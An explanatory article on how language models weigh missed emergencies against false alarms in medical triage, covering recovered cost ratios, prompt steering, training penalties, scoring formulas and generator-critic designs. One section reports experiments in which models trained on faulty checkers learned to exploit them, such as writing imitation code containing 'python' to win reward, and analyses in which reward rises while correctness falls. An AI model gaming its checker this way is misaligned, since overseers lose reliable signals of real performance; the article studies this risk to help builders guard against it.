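Yamin and colleagues reused the vignettes to separate those two explanations. They tested two models each from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini), Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) and DeepSeek (V4 Pro and V4 Flash). They ran each model at three settings for how much it reasons before answering, for 18 configurations in total.

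For each case, one query asked only for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now, without mentioning costs or a decision. A second query, in a fresh context, presented the same case and asked for a yes or no on whether the patient should go to the emergency department. Separating the queries stops the model from adjusting its probability to suit its decision.

The probabilities and decisions together reveal the ratio. If a model sends patients to hospital whenever it puts their risk above 20%, it acts as though a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Real decisions are less tidy, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of escalation at each stated probability. An earlier study by the same group, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, sets out the model behind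 such fits. It assumes that the decision-maker compares expected costs with some random noise. With only two options, to escalate or to wait, it reduces to

chance of escalating = 1 / (1 + exp[(1 − p) × C_FP − p × C_FN])

where p is the model's stated probability of an emergency and C_FP and C_FN are the two error costs. The chance is one half when the expected costs are equal, which is the decision threshold derived earlier. The fit chooses the two costs that make the observed decisions most likely. Suppose it gives C_FP = 2 and C_FN = 10. The curve then crosses one half at p = 2/12, or 16.7%, and the recovered cost ratio is 5. Only the ratio has a meaning as a preference. Costs of 20 and 100 would give the same threshold and a steeper curve, so the size of the costs reflects how consistently the model applies its threshold.

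The recovered ratio is relative to the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If a model halves every risk, as in the earlier example, a recovered ratio of 9 is a ratio of 4 relative to the true risks. Fitting the curve is easier because it requires no clinical labels, but without them it cannot detect this problem.

Asking a model for its cost ratio is an unreliable way to find the ratio it acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tried this with four models on four diagnostic tasks, including diabetes and fever in children. The costs the models reported accounted for 24 to 60% of their decisions, depending on the model and how the question was asked. Costs inferred from their behaviour accounted for 61 to 82%.

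### What the models did without instructions

Yamin and colleagues judged the models against physicians' labels on two sets of cases. The primary set has 576 cases, of which 64 are clear emergencies and 512 are non-emergencies. It excludes 384 cases on the border between C and D. The expanded set has all 1,248 cases, including the later textbook scenarios. It counts the borderline cases as emergencies, which gives 640 emergencies and 608 non-emergencies.

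The models ranked patients by risk very well on the primary set, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 0.99. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of these emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other models in the main comparison caught 94 to 100% without any instruction about costs, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%. On the expanded set, the area fell to between 0.88 and 0.94 for the models at high reasoning. The expanded set is probably the better guide, because its emergencies come from 20 scenarios, while those in the primary set come from the two diagnoses that the reviewer criticised.

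The default ratios, recovered from all 1,248 cases, ranged from moderately to strongly cautious. They differed between models and between reasoning settings of the same model, so a team that turns reasoning down to save money may change how its system weighs a missed emergency. Each model's recovered ratio and probabilities together reproduced about 80 to 100% of its decisions.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against referral explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. Results from GPT-5-mini, the model reported to power the service, partly support this. When the prompt stated that a miss cost five or ten times as much as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies caught in the primary set rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. But lowering the threshold for referral normally adds false alarms, so this result suggests that the model started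 below the ROC curve and that something other than a high threshold caused some of the misses.

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this gap. At the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, perhaps because it did not apply one consistent cost ratio. They could not investigate further because the version Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt.

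### How closely models follow a stated ratio

Yamin and colleagues then put seven ratios into the decision prompt, from 1:100 (a false alarm is a hundred times worse than a miss) through 1:1 to 100:1, and inferred the ratio each model acted on.

GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models did so when they reasoned before answering, but without reasoning they stayed cautious and barely adjusted to the ratio in the prompt. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning setting, but not far enough, especially when the prompt specified a ratio of 0.1 or 100.

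A builder could easily miss that a model is ignoring the instruction. If the model's default ratio is about 10 and the builder asks for 10, a single test looks like a success. Asking for 1 and 100 as well would show that the prompt has no effect.

The earlier diagnostic study by Yamin, Tang and colleagues found steering less reliable. It measured how two ratios changed, one for misses against false alarms and one for deferral against false alarms. GPT-5 moved away from the requested value in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Adding a probability to the prompt made decisions more consistent but changed the ratios, and models became less willing to defer. If a designer starts passing the generator's probability to the critic, the critic's ratio may change too.

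Small models, which a hospital might run on its own computers, have more basic problems. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on decisions from 20 datasets in medicine, finance and other fields. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. Their probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence was the same. Reasoning step by step cut the contradictions to between 5 and 8% of decisions in three of the models. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) reduced contradictions in all six models when they answered directly, but less so when the costs were described in unfamiliar ways.

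### The answer format as a rival explanation

A model may also give a wrong triage level because of the answer format it has to use. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues examined the internals of three small open models in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026, first titled "Internal representation, not clinical knowledge"): two sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen3-8B. They gave each model the 60 vignettes in patient-style wording and asked for either a letter or free text.

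A probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency, separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats while the model was reading the case. The area under the curve was 0.95 to 1.00. Just before the answer, it fell to about 0.87 in the smaller Gemma, 0.8 in the larger one and 0.5, no better than guessing, in Qwen. By then, internal features related to medicine were no longer active, and those related to the multiple-choice instructions dominated.

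The smaller Gemma's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a fixed cost ratio. It chose an acceptable level in 55% of cases when it had to give a letter and in 72% when it answered in free text. Shuffling which letter stood for which level raised the 55% to 70%. The order of the letters doesn't change the cost of a missed emergency, so it would not affect a model that simply weighed costs.

The evidence has limits. The letter format helped the larger Gemma, which scored 82% with letters and 72% in free text. With letters, Qwen chose an acceptable level in 45 of 60 cases even though the probe found no usable signal just before its answer, so the probe must miss some of the information the model uses. Altering the internal features linked to the format changed at most two of 60 answers. The researchers therefore describe these features as correlates of the effect and do not claim to have found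 its cause.

Under both explanations, a model can recognize an emergency and still recommend waiting. They differ on why, and both may be right. GPT-5.4's decisions followed the stated cost ratio when the answer format stayed the same, so format cannot be the whole explanation, but a cost ratio cannot explain why shuffling the letters had an effect. The studies also used different models. A builder should therefore treat a recovered ratio as specific to the model, reasoning setting, prompt and answer format used, and measure it again if any of them changes.

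### Three ways to set the ratio without training

The designer can state the ratio in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues told the model that a missed emergency costs 10 and an unnecessary visit costs 1, and instructed it to minimise the expected cost. Clinicians can read and debate such an instruction, but the model has to turn it into a threshold and apply it.

A second option is to state the threshold itself in the prompt, such as escalating if the probability is at least 0.09, so the model doesn't have to calculate it from the cost ratio. This produced similar results to stating the ratio, and models without reasoning mostly kept to low thresholds even when the prompt specified high ones.

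In the third option, ordinary code makes the decision by comparing the model's probability with a threshold. To set the threshold, the hospital collects cases that its clinicians have reviewed, counts the errors at each possible threshold, weights each miss by the agreed ratio and picks the threshold with the lowest total. This works even if the model ignores instructions, as long as it ranks patients well and gives them different probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found that weaker models gave probabilities within a narrow range, which makes it harder to separate patients with a threshold.

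Fitting the threshold also corrects for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, which matters because most of the 18 configurations were poorly calibrated. Suppose a critic's stated probabilities are half the true risk and the agreed ratio is 10. If the critic follows either kind of prompt perfectly, it escalates when its stated probability reaches 9.1%. The true risk is then 18.2%, so the critic is acting on a ratio of 4.5. The ratio recovered from its stated probabilities would still be 10, and the prompt would appear to have worked. A threshold fitted on enough reviewed cases would be close to a stated probability of 4.5%, which corresponds to the correct true risk of 9.1%.

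The reviewed cases must resemble the patients the system will see. Emergencies slightly outnumber non-emergencies in the expanded set of vignettes, while the illustrative cohort of 1,000 patients has 19 non-emergencies for each emergency, so the odds of an emergency are 20 times higher in the vignettes. If the model scores emergencies and non-emergencies the same way in both groups, a threshold fitted on the vignettes for a cost ratio of 5 would act like a threshold for a ratio of 100 in the cohort. The hospital can correct this by weighting the reviewed cases to match its own patients.

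The modest sample of local cases that Yamin and colleagues suggest may be enough for a model that triages everyone, but a critic that reviews only the patients the generator left in the queue needs far more. In the illustrative cohort, clinicians would have to review all 865 of those patients to find 10 missed emergencies, and a threshold based on 10 emergencies could shift a lot if one or two of them were different. Adding known misses from past records would help, again with weights to restore the real proportions.

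For most critics, the fitted threshold is the best default because it depends least on the model following instructions and corrects the most common error in the model's probabilities. Stating the cost ratio to a capable model is a reasonable start when a hospital has few reviewed cases, or when the critic has to argue its objection in words rather than return a number.

### A procedure for the critic's prompt

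None of these studies tested a critic. Yamin and colleagues steered single models that made their own decisions about vignettes. The steps below adapt their method to critics, which is an extrapolation because a critic also reads another model's draft and may work mainly on patients whom that model rated as safe.

1. Collect reviewed cases of the kind the critic will receive, with the generator's real drafts.
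2. Ask the critic for the probability that the patient needs emergency care now, without mentioning costs. Do this with and without the draft, to see how far the draft pulls the estimate.
3. In a separate query, with the draft included, ask for the critic's decision in the exact format the live system will use. Fit the curve to these decisions and the probabilities given with the draft to recover the default ratio.
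4. Add the agreed ratio to the decision prompt and recover the ratio again. Repeat with much lower and much higher ratios to check that the critic responds to the number.
5. Compare the resulting decisions with the clinicians' labels, since a critic can follow the ratio faithfully and still apply it to the wrong probabilities.
6. If the critic ignores or only partly follows the instruction, or its probabilities are consistently off, use its probability with a fitted threshold instead.

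The number in step 2 has to be the probability of an emergency, not the critic's confidence in its answer. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. A critic that defers to confident drafts would have accepted all 23 errors.

For step 4, the instruction might read: "Leaving a true emergency in the queue costs 10. Escalating a patient who could have waited costs 1. Choose the action with the lower expected cost." The costs should refer to what happens to the patient. If they refer to whether the critic agrees with the draft, the critic may treat disagreement itself as an error to avoid.

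Many designers would instead write "err on the side of caution". That phrase indicates which error is worse but not by how much, so the ratio could be 2 or 200. It also leaves out the cost of a false alarm, and models may not detect the omission. When Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues removed one or both costs from some of their prompts, the small models, when answering directly, correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11 to 43% of cases.

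Unquantified wording can still have a large effect. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, gave ChatGPT 24 urgent cases under three prompts, written for a patient, a general physician and an orthopaedic surgeon. No prompt included instructions on how to weigh under-triage against over-triage, yet ChatGPT under-triaged 10 cases with the patient prompt, 6 with the physician prompt and 3 with the surgeon prompt. Each prompt ran only once per case, so chance may account for part of the difference. But a builder who chose the patient prompt over the surgeon prompt for its friendly tone could unintentionally more than triple the number of under-triaged cases.

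A vague phrase could produce the right cost ratio, but the builder would have to measure the ratio to know. Stating a number takes no more effort, and if a model update later changes the critic's behaviour, the builder can use that number as the target when correcting it.

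## Building unequal penalties into training and scoring

A prompt or a threshold sets how heavily one error counts relative to another at the moment of decision, without changing the model. A builder can also put this weighting into the penalty that training minimises, or into the score used to choose among candidate systems. On a five-level scale, the builder has to weight many different mistakes, not just missed emergencies and unnecessary escalations.

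### A penalty for five levels

Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, count the levels between the assigned level and the true one, then multiply by a weight that is larger for under-triage:

under-triage penalty = w_under × number of levels too low in urgency

over-triage penalty = w_over × number of levels too high in urgency

With weights of 3 and 1, the penalty is 3 for recording a true level 2 as level 3 and 6 for recording it as level 4. The penalty for recording a true level 3 as level 2 is 1.

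Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.3 probability of being level 2 and a 0.7 probability of being level 3. Assigning level 2 has a 0.7 chance of being wrong, with a penalty of 1, so its expected penalty is 0.7. Assigning level 3 has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, with a penalty of 3, so its expected penalty is 0.9. Level 2 is the better choice, although level 3 is more than twice as likely.

A shortcut for any set of probabilities is to add them up from level 1 downwards and stop at the first level where the total reaches w_over / (w_over + w_under). With w_under = 3 and w_over = 1, the cut-off is 25%, and this patient's total first passes it at level 2, where it reaches 30%. The cut-off is the threshold 1 / (1 + r) from the yes-or-no decision, applied at all four boundaries between levels.

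That uniformity is a weakness because recording a 4 as a 5 gets the same penalty as the more dangerous mistake of recording a 2 as a 3. A cost matrix avoids this by setting a separate penalty for each pair of true and assigned levels. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained with an asymmetric matrix underestimated severity less often, and by less, than those trained with a symmetric one. But a five-level matrix needs 20 penalties, and hospitals already have trouble agreeing on one ratio.

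### The penalty in a trained classifier

CRS-Triage is a trained classifier, not a generator-critic loop. A small neural network processes the vital signs, and BioClinicalBERT, a language model that converts clinical text into numbers, processes the patient's main complaint. During training, the penalty is calculated from the model's probabilities and the triage level on the patient's record. If that level is 2 and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to level 3, the penalty is 3 × 0.7, or 2.1.

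Qiang and colleagues tested four ratios on MIMIC-IV-ED, a research dataset of 418,100 adult emergency visits. The last column below is the added over-triage at each step divided by the under-triage avoided.

| Penalty ratio | Under-triage | Over-triage | Points of over-triage added per point of under-triage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 0.8 |
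| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 2.1 |

Up to a ratio of 3, each step removes more under-triage than the over-triage it adds. If both rates are shares of all patients, the proportion given exactly the right level rises from 74.4% to 75.3%. The step from 3 to 5 adds much more over-triage for each point of under-triage it removes. A second dataset, MC-MED, shows the same pattern, with successive steps adding 0.6, 0.9 and 1.9 points of over-triage per point of under-triage removed.

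Qiang and colleagues chose a ratio of 3 as a practical compromise between the two errors and overall predictive performance, a judgement based on accuracy rather than harm. A hospital that considers one under-triage as bad as ten over-triages would accept 2.1 extra over-triages to avoid one under-triage, and would want to try ratios above 5.

The exchange rates also suggest that the trained model escalates less than the penalty alone would make it. A model that minimised only the penalty would keep escalating until avoiding one more under-triage added about as many over-triages as the ratio. If most errors are off by one level, raising the ratio from 3 to 5 should therefore add between 3 and 5 over-triages for each under-triage avoided, but it added only 2.1. A likely reason is that the penalty is only one of four terms in the training loss, and the main term rewards accurate classification.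 A ratio in a training penalty, like a ratio in a prompt, therefore needs to be checked by measuring its effect on the model's decisions.

The sweep also helps separate bias from better discrimination. CRS-Triage under-triages 9.6% of patients, compared with 13.1% for a simpler model that combines the same data. With equal weights, CRS-Triage under-triages 13.0%, so nearly all of that advantage depends on the penalty. A reader who compared only the under-triage rates would credit it to the design. The design does discriminate better, though. On a score that gives every triage level equal importance, it reaches 0.744 with equal weights, against 0.707 for the simpler model.

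If the penalty ratio is trained into a model, a hospital has to retrain the model to change the ratio. A critic that also applies the ratio to that model's output may apply the same caution twice.

### A reward for a small language model

In *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) built unequal penalties into a language model that assigns the triage level itself. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on records from a children's emergency department in Korea. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write four answers to each case, gives each answer a reward, and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

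An answer that matched the nurse's level on Korea's five-level scale earned the highest reward. Under-triage drew a larger penalty than over-triage, and rating a true level 1 or 2 case as level 4 or 5 brought an extra penalty. Lee and colleagues kept the over-triage penalty modest to discourage the model from rating every child as urgent. The article describes only the relative sizes of the weights, and the coefficients are in a supplementary table.

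They compared the model with XGBoost on 14,832 visits. XGBoost combines many decision trees and here used only structured data such as vital signs.

| | Language model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the nurse's level | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| True level 1 or 2 placed at 4 or 5 | 97 children (0.65%) | 143 children (0.96%) |
| Over-triage | 26.6% | 14.5% |
| True level 1 placed at level 1 | 38.2% | 52.2% |
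| True level 2 placed at level 2 | 28.1% | 62.2% |

The language model made 46 fewer severe errors but over-triaged 1,785 more children, about 39 for each severe error avoided. The entire reduction in severe errors was among level 2 children. Of the 251 children at level 1, each model placed four at level 4 or 5. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model that recognises only 38.2% of level 1 cases is unsuitable for finding the sickest children on its own.

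The language model looks worse once one-level errors are counted. The published error counts imply that it placed about 900 of the 1,418 level 2 children at level 3, while XGBoost placed fewer than 400 there. The extra penalty and the main safety measure cover only errors that skip level 3. The language model made fewer of those errors but many more one-level errors, which can still leave a seriously ill child waiting.

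GRPO may have weakened the penalty. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. If the four answers contain only two different levels, the size of the gap between their rewards no longer matters after the division. For patients like the one with a 0.3 chance of level 2, the penalty is meant to make a case that turns out to be level 2 count three times as much as one that turns out to be level 3. After the division, both count equally, so training favours the more common level 3. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of training with imperfect checkers, describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division. If Lee and colleagues used the standard form, this could explain some of the cases in which level 2 children were assigned level 3.

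The study cannot show how much effect the unequal reward had, because it has no run with equal penalties. XGBoost is a weak substitute for that run because it used different inputs and its training also gave extra weight to the rare levels. In another run, Lee and colleagues rebalanced the levels in the training data and trained for twice as long. Accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the model recognised only 27.6% of level 4 cases. They suggest that the rebalancing and the reward together pushed the model toward more urgent levels, though the longer training may also have contributed.

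Some misses are unrelated to the penalty weights. One of the four level 1 patients the model placed at level 4 was an 18-year-old with a history of mood disorder, whose complaint was recorded as "DI". The model interpreted this as diarrhoea, but it meant drug ingestion, and a larger penalty for under-triage would not have taught the model the abbreviation.

### Scores for choosing between systems

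A builder who trains nothing still has to choose between prompts, models and critics, and the score used for that choice also implies a cost ratio. Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, automated the choice. A language model rewrote small triage programs, a score ranked the results, and the best programs became the starting points for further rewriting. For 45 vignettes, divided equally between emergencies, patients who needed an appointment and patients who could care for themselves, the score was:

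fitness = 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × sensitivity to emergencies

Programs with accuracy below 50% were ineligible. This excludes a program that labels every case an emergency, since it would be right in only a third of cases.

The best program raised accuracy from 77.3% to 87.1% and sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.97. The score gave emergencies only a little extra weight. Each correctly classified vignette adds 0.85/45 to the score, and each of the 15 emergencies adds another 0.15/15 if caught, so missing an emergency lowers the score about 1.5 times as much as any other error. The starting program missed 40% of emergencies, so correcting those errors also raised accuracy and needed little extra weight. The ratio changes with the share of emergencies. In the illustrative cohort, where 5% of patients are emergencies, the same formula would make a miss count about 4.5 times as much as another error.

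Sviridov and colleagues searched for programs and scored them on the same 45 vignettes, which risks overfitting. On 48 vignettes from another source, the winning program identified every emergency, but its overall accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 82.2% for the program it replaced. It correctly classified only 57% of the patients who needed a routine appointment, down from 76%.

For predicting ESI levels from hospital records, they used another formula:

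fitness = 0.65 × exact accuracy + 0.25 × range accuracy + 0.10 × sensitivity to level 1

Range accuracy also counts an answer one level too urgent as correct. For a level 3 patient, answering 3 scores 0.90 and answering 2 scores 0.25. Calling a level 2 patient a 3 scores 0. Choosing level 2 over level 3 therefore gives a higher expected score only if the probability of level 2 is above about 42%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 1.4. The patient with a 30% chance of level 2 would be assigned level 3. Sviridov and colleagues call this objective "safety-weighted", but at this boundary it favors the more urgent level much less than CRS-Triage's ratio of 3 does.

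One program from this search, MIMIC-011, seemed usefully cautious on the test patients. It under-triaged 15.8% of them, compared with 21.6% for the highest-scoring program, and caught 79.8% of level 1 cases. It then classified all 93 patients in the two vignette sets as emergencies, a result that would look perfect to a builder who checked only for missed emergencies. Its code assigned level 1 to anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 90 and treated a missing reading as zero. The vignettes had no structured vital signs, so every patient appeared to be in shock.

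Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, scored systems by what later happened to the patients. Their system retrieves similar past cases and sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines before assigning a triage level. They compared it with the hospital's nurses and the same language model without retrieval, on 226 patients whose outcomes they could follow.

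The weighted harm index adds 5 points for each patient placed in one of the two non-urgent categories who turned out to be critically ill, and 2 for each patient placed there who turned out to need hospital admission or substantial treatment. It adds 1 for each patient placed in an urgent category who needed neither. Per 100 patients, the retrieval system scored 13.7, the nurses 19.5 and the baseline model 20.3.

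The retrieval system, the nurses and the baseline model never put a critically ill patient in a non-urgent category, so the weight of 5 never applied. The index effectively weighted only 2-point errors against 1-point errors. It can be recalculated with other weights from the published counts. The retrieval system made 6 of the 2-point errors and 19 of the 1-point errors, the nurses made 13 and 18, and the baseline model made 8 and 30.

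| Points for each of the less severe misses | Retrieval system | Nurses | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 31 | 38 |
| 2, as published | 31 | 44 | 46 |
| 5 | 49 | 83 | 70 |
| 10 | 79 | 148 | 110 |

The retrieval system has the lowest total at every weight in the table, so its first place does not depend on weighting a miss at 2. The nurses come second at that weight, but the baseline model overtakes them when the weight exceeds 2.4. The counts are small, however, and the difference between the retrieval system and the nurses was not statistically significant.

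The index also does not penalize some dangerous errors. Placing a critically ill patient in category 3, which has a target wait of 30 minutes, adds nothing to it. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a set of 200 vignettes from Nigerian primary care, has a similar gap in its "lenient" sensitivity, the share of urgent referrals that a model does not send to the lowest of three levels. A model that put all 100 urgent referrals at the middle level would score 100%. Before using such a score to choose a critic, a builder can look for the worst error it does not penalize, since a search for high scores may well find systems that make that error.

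### Training a generator on a biased critic's verdicts

A critic can judge every draft a generator produces, while clinicians can review only some, so developers may want to train the generator on the critic's approvals and objections. Experiments have shown what may go wrong with this approach, but they used arithmetic, logic, mathematics and programming tasks. Because none of the tasks were clinical, the results suggest risks for triage but don't measure them.

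In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker whose mistakes they controlled. When the checker made a moderate number of random mistakes, training slowed but ended at a similar level. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly caused delay, because the models learned to avoid the format. Consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model learned to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary result. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

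Egashira and colleagues' test of one-sided error is the closest to a biased critic. At first, the checker accepted any answer within a set margin above or below the correct one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly everything, and progress stopped. They then halved the margin, so that the checker accepted only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, and in some cases their accuracy collapsed, probably because errors on one side consistently push the model in one direction.

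A critic biased toward urgency could push a generator in the same way. If it objects to drafts that understate urgency but accepts drafts that overstate it, a generator can earn full approval by assigning level 1 to everyone. The critic's approval rate would rise throughout training while the triage became useless. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive conditions under which a model's reward rises as its correctness falls. They also show that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a checker accepts.

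One way to limit the damage is to train only on reliable verdicts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checkers whose rejections are trustworthy but whose approvals are not. For example, a program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have faults. The method makes rejected answers less likely and never treats an accepted answer as correct. It also ignores any group in which the checker rejected every answer, because such a group provides no information about what to do instead. Trained this way, the smaller of two models solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, averaged across five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% when trained with GRPO.

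Using this method with an urgency-biased critic would be a mistake, because its objections are less reliable than its approvals. When Xu and colleagues had a language model check its own mathematics, 96 to 97% of its rejections were right. In the illustrative cohort, by contrast, a critic that escalates 50 of the remaining patients to find 5 emergencies is wrong in 90% of its objections. Those objections are worth making at a cost ratio of 10, but as training labels they would train the generator to treat 45 patients who could have waited as emergencies.

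Clinicians' labels can correct some of this. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checkers with a correct one. Using the correct checker once every ten steps largely repaired the runs that had stopped improving, but the run that collapsed needed it every second step. Moya and colleagues added audits of correctness and found that auditing only part of the output can reduce accepted errors while increasing correct answers. For triage, the audits would have to include patients whom the generator escalated and the critic approved, because a critic biased toward urgency is least likely to flag mistakes in those cases.

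## Choosing what the critic may do to a decision

The power a designer gives the critic determines which kind of error the critic can add and which model has the last word.

| Power | Error it can add | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| Advice the generator may ignore | Either, depending on the generator's response | The generator |
| Escalation only | Over-triage | The critic if it raises the level, otherwise the generator |
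| Revision in both directions | Either | The critic |
| One vote among several, where any vote to escalate wins | Over-triage | Any member that votes to escalate |

The examples below add an invented critic to the illustrative cohort. It reviews the 865 patients whom the generator left in the queue. It objects to the generator's decision for 60% of the 10 missed emergencies and, wrongly, for 10% of the other 855 patients. On average, it makes 6 correct objections and 85.5 wrong ones per group of 1,000 patients.

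### Advice the generator may ignore

If the generator accepted half of the objections at random, it would recover 3 emergencies and add about 43 false alarms. Both numbers halve, so the ratio stays at 14.25 false alarms per recovered emergency. Advice works better than an order only if the generator accepts correct objections at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it accepted 80% of the correct objections and 40% of the wrong ones, it would recover 4.8 emergencies and add 34.2 false alarms, or about 7 per recovered emergency.

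The generator may also keep its draft regardless of the feedback it receives. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to decide from titles and abstracts which papers belonged in eight reviews of drug research. If the model reported low or medium confidence, or used a word such as "borderline", it received a second prompt that included the output of a separate trained classifier and asked it to reconsider. About 22% of papers got a second pass, and Rahgozar and Mortezaagha report that the model changed none of its decisions. There was no separate critic, so the study tests how a model responds to new evidence, not to another model's objection.

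The report of zero changes is also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The first pass used the same prompt as the baseline, at a setting meant to make answers repeatable, so without any changes the two versions should have scored the same. But the two-pass version had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in all eight reviews, and it found a smaller share of the relevant papers in six of them. Random variation is unlikely to raise the score every time. The study therefore does not establish that models never act on advice, and a builder should count how often the generator does.

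### Raising urgency but never lowering it

Under an escalation-only rule, the system acts on every objection that a draft is not urgent enough and ignores every objection that it is too urgent. In the cohort, this raises the number of emergencies caught from 40 to 46 (sensitivity from 80% to 92%) and the number of false alarms from 95 to 180.5 (from 10% to 19% of non-emergencies). The critic adds 14.25 false alarms for each extra emergency it catches. It is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than 14.25 times as bad as a false alarm, and at an agreed ratio of 10 it does more harm than good.

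The general formula is

break-even ratio = (L × f) / (M × c)

Here M is the number of emergencies the generator missed and L is the number of non-emergencies it left in the queue. The critic catches a share c of the first group and wrongly escalates a share f of the second. The same formula in terms of the generator's own rates is

break-even ratio = [(1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-alarm rate)] / [prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)] × (f / c)

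The factor before f / c depends on the patients and the generator, and equals 85.5 in the cohort. At an agreed ratio of 10, c must therefore be at least 8.55 times f. A critic that catches 60% of the misses can wrongly escalate at most about 7% of the other patients.

A better generator raises the break-even ratio. If the generator's sensitivity rises to 90% and its false-alarm rate stays the same, the critic recovers 3 patients for the same 85.5 false alarms, and the break-even ratio doubles to 28.5. At 95% sensitivity, the ratio is 57. The remaining misses may also be harder to spot. If the critic catches only 40% of them at 90% generator sensitivity, the ratio is about 43. A critic that was useful may therefore become harmful after a hospital upgrades its generator.

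The main argument for the rule is that even a critic with poor judgement cannot turn an emergency that the generator caught into a miss. Ordinary code can enforce the rule more reliably than a prompt can. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a triage system for patients' messages in Kinyarwanda in which the database rejects any change that would lower a patient's urgency. The list of terms that would trigger an escalation is still empty, so the system shows how to enforce the rule but not whether the rule helps patients.

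An escalation-only critic can never reduce sensitivity, so sensitivity alone is a poor test of it. Bayizere reports a similar problem with an acceptance test that checked only the share of critical cases a model recognised. A model passed while labelling almost every urgent case as critical.

### Revision in both directions

An escalation-only critic leaves the generator's 95 false alarms in place. A critic that can also lower urgency could remove some of them, but it could create new misses. Suppose the invented critic reviewed all 1,000 patients, with the same error rates throughout, and its verdict always replaced the draft. It would catch 30 of the 50 emergencies and raise 95 false alarms. The generator alone catches 40 with the same number of false alarms, so the loop would be worse than having no critic.

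This critic does damage because it lowers patients too readily. The generator escalated 135 patients, of whom 95 were false alarms and 40 were emergencies. On average, the critic would lower 85.5 of the false alarms and 16 of the emergencies. It would avoid about 5.3 false alarms for each emergency it newly missed, which is worthwhile only if a missed emergency is less than 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A more careful critic might lower only the patients it considers very safe, say 19 of the false alarms and, on average, 0.4 of the emergencies. It would avoid 47.5 false alarms for each new miss, which is worthwhile even if a missed emergency is 10 or 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

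A ban on lowering urgency therefore has a drawback. If the critic's probabilities are well calibrated, the best policy is to lower the urgency of any patient whose risk is below 1 / (1 + r), the same threshold that governs escalation. But a hospital has to know what fraction of emergencies the critic would lower, and it needs many reviewed emergencies to tell a rate of 1% from one of 5%. Until it has them, allowing only escalation is the safer default.

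### Asking the critic again

A designer can run the critic several times and escalate the patient if the critic objects in any round. Suppose the rounds are independent, and each catches 60% (c) of the misses still in the queue and wrongly escalates 10% (f) of the remaining non-emergencies. Round two recovers 2.4 emergencies and raises about 77 false alarms, or 32 per emergency. Round three recovers 0.96 and raises about 69, or 72 per emergency. The number of false alarms per recovered emergency grows by a factor of (1 − f) / (1 − c) with each round, here 2.25, because each round removes a larger share of the remaining emergencies than of the other patients.

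Rounds are unlikely to be independent in practice. If nobody has recorded the warfarin, the critic will probably miss the danger every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) provides a theory of such correlated rounds for systems that release an answer only if a verifier accepts it in every round. An escalation-only critic works the same way, since a patient stays in the queue only if every round accepts the generator's decision.

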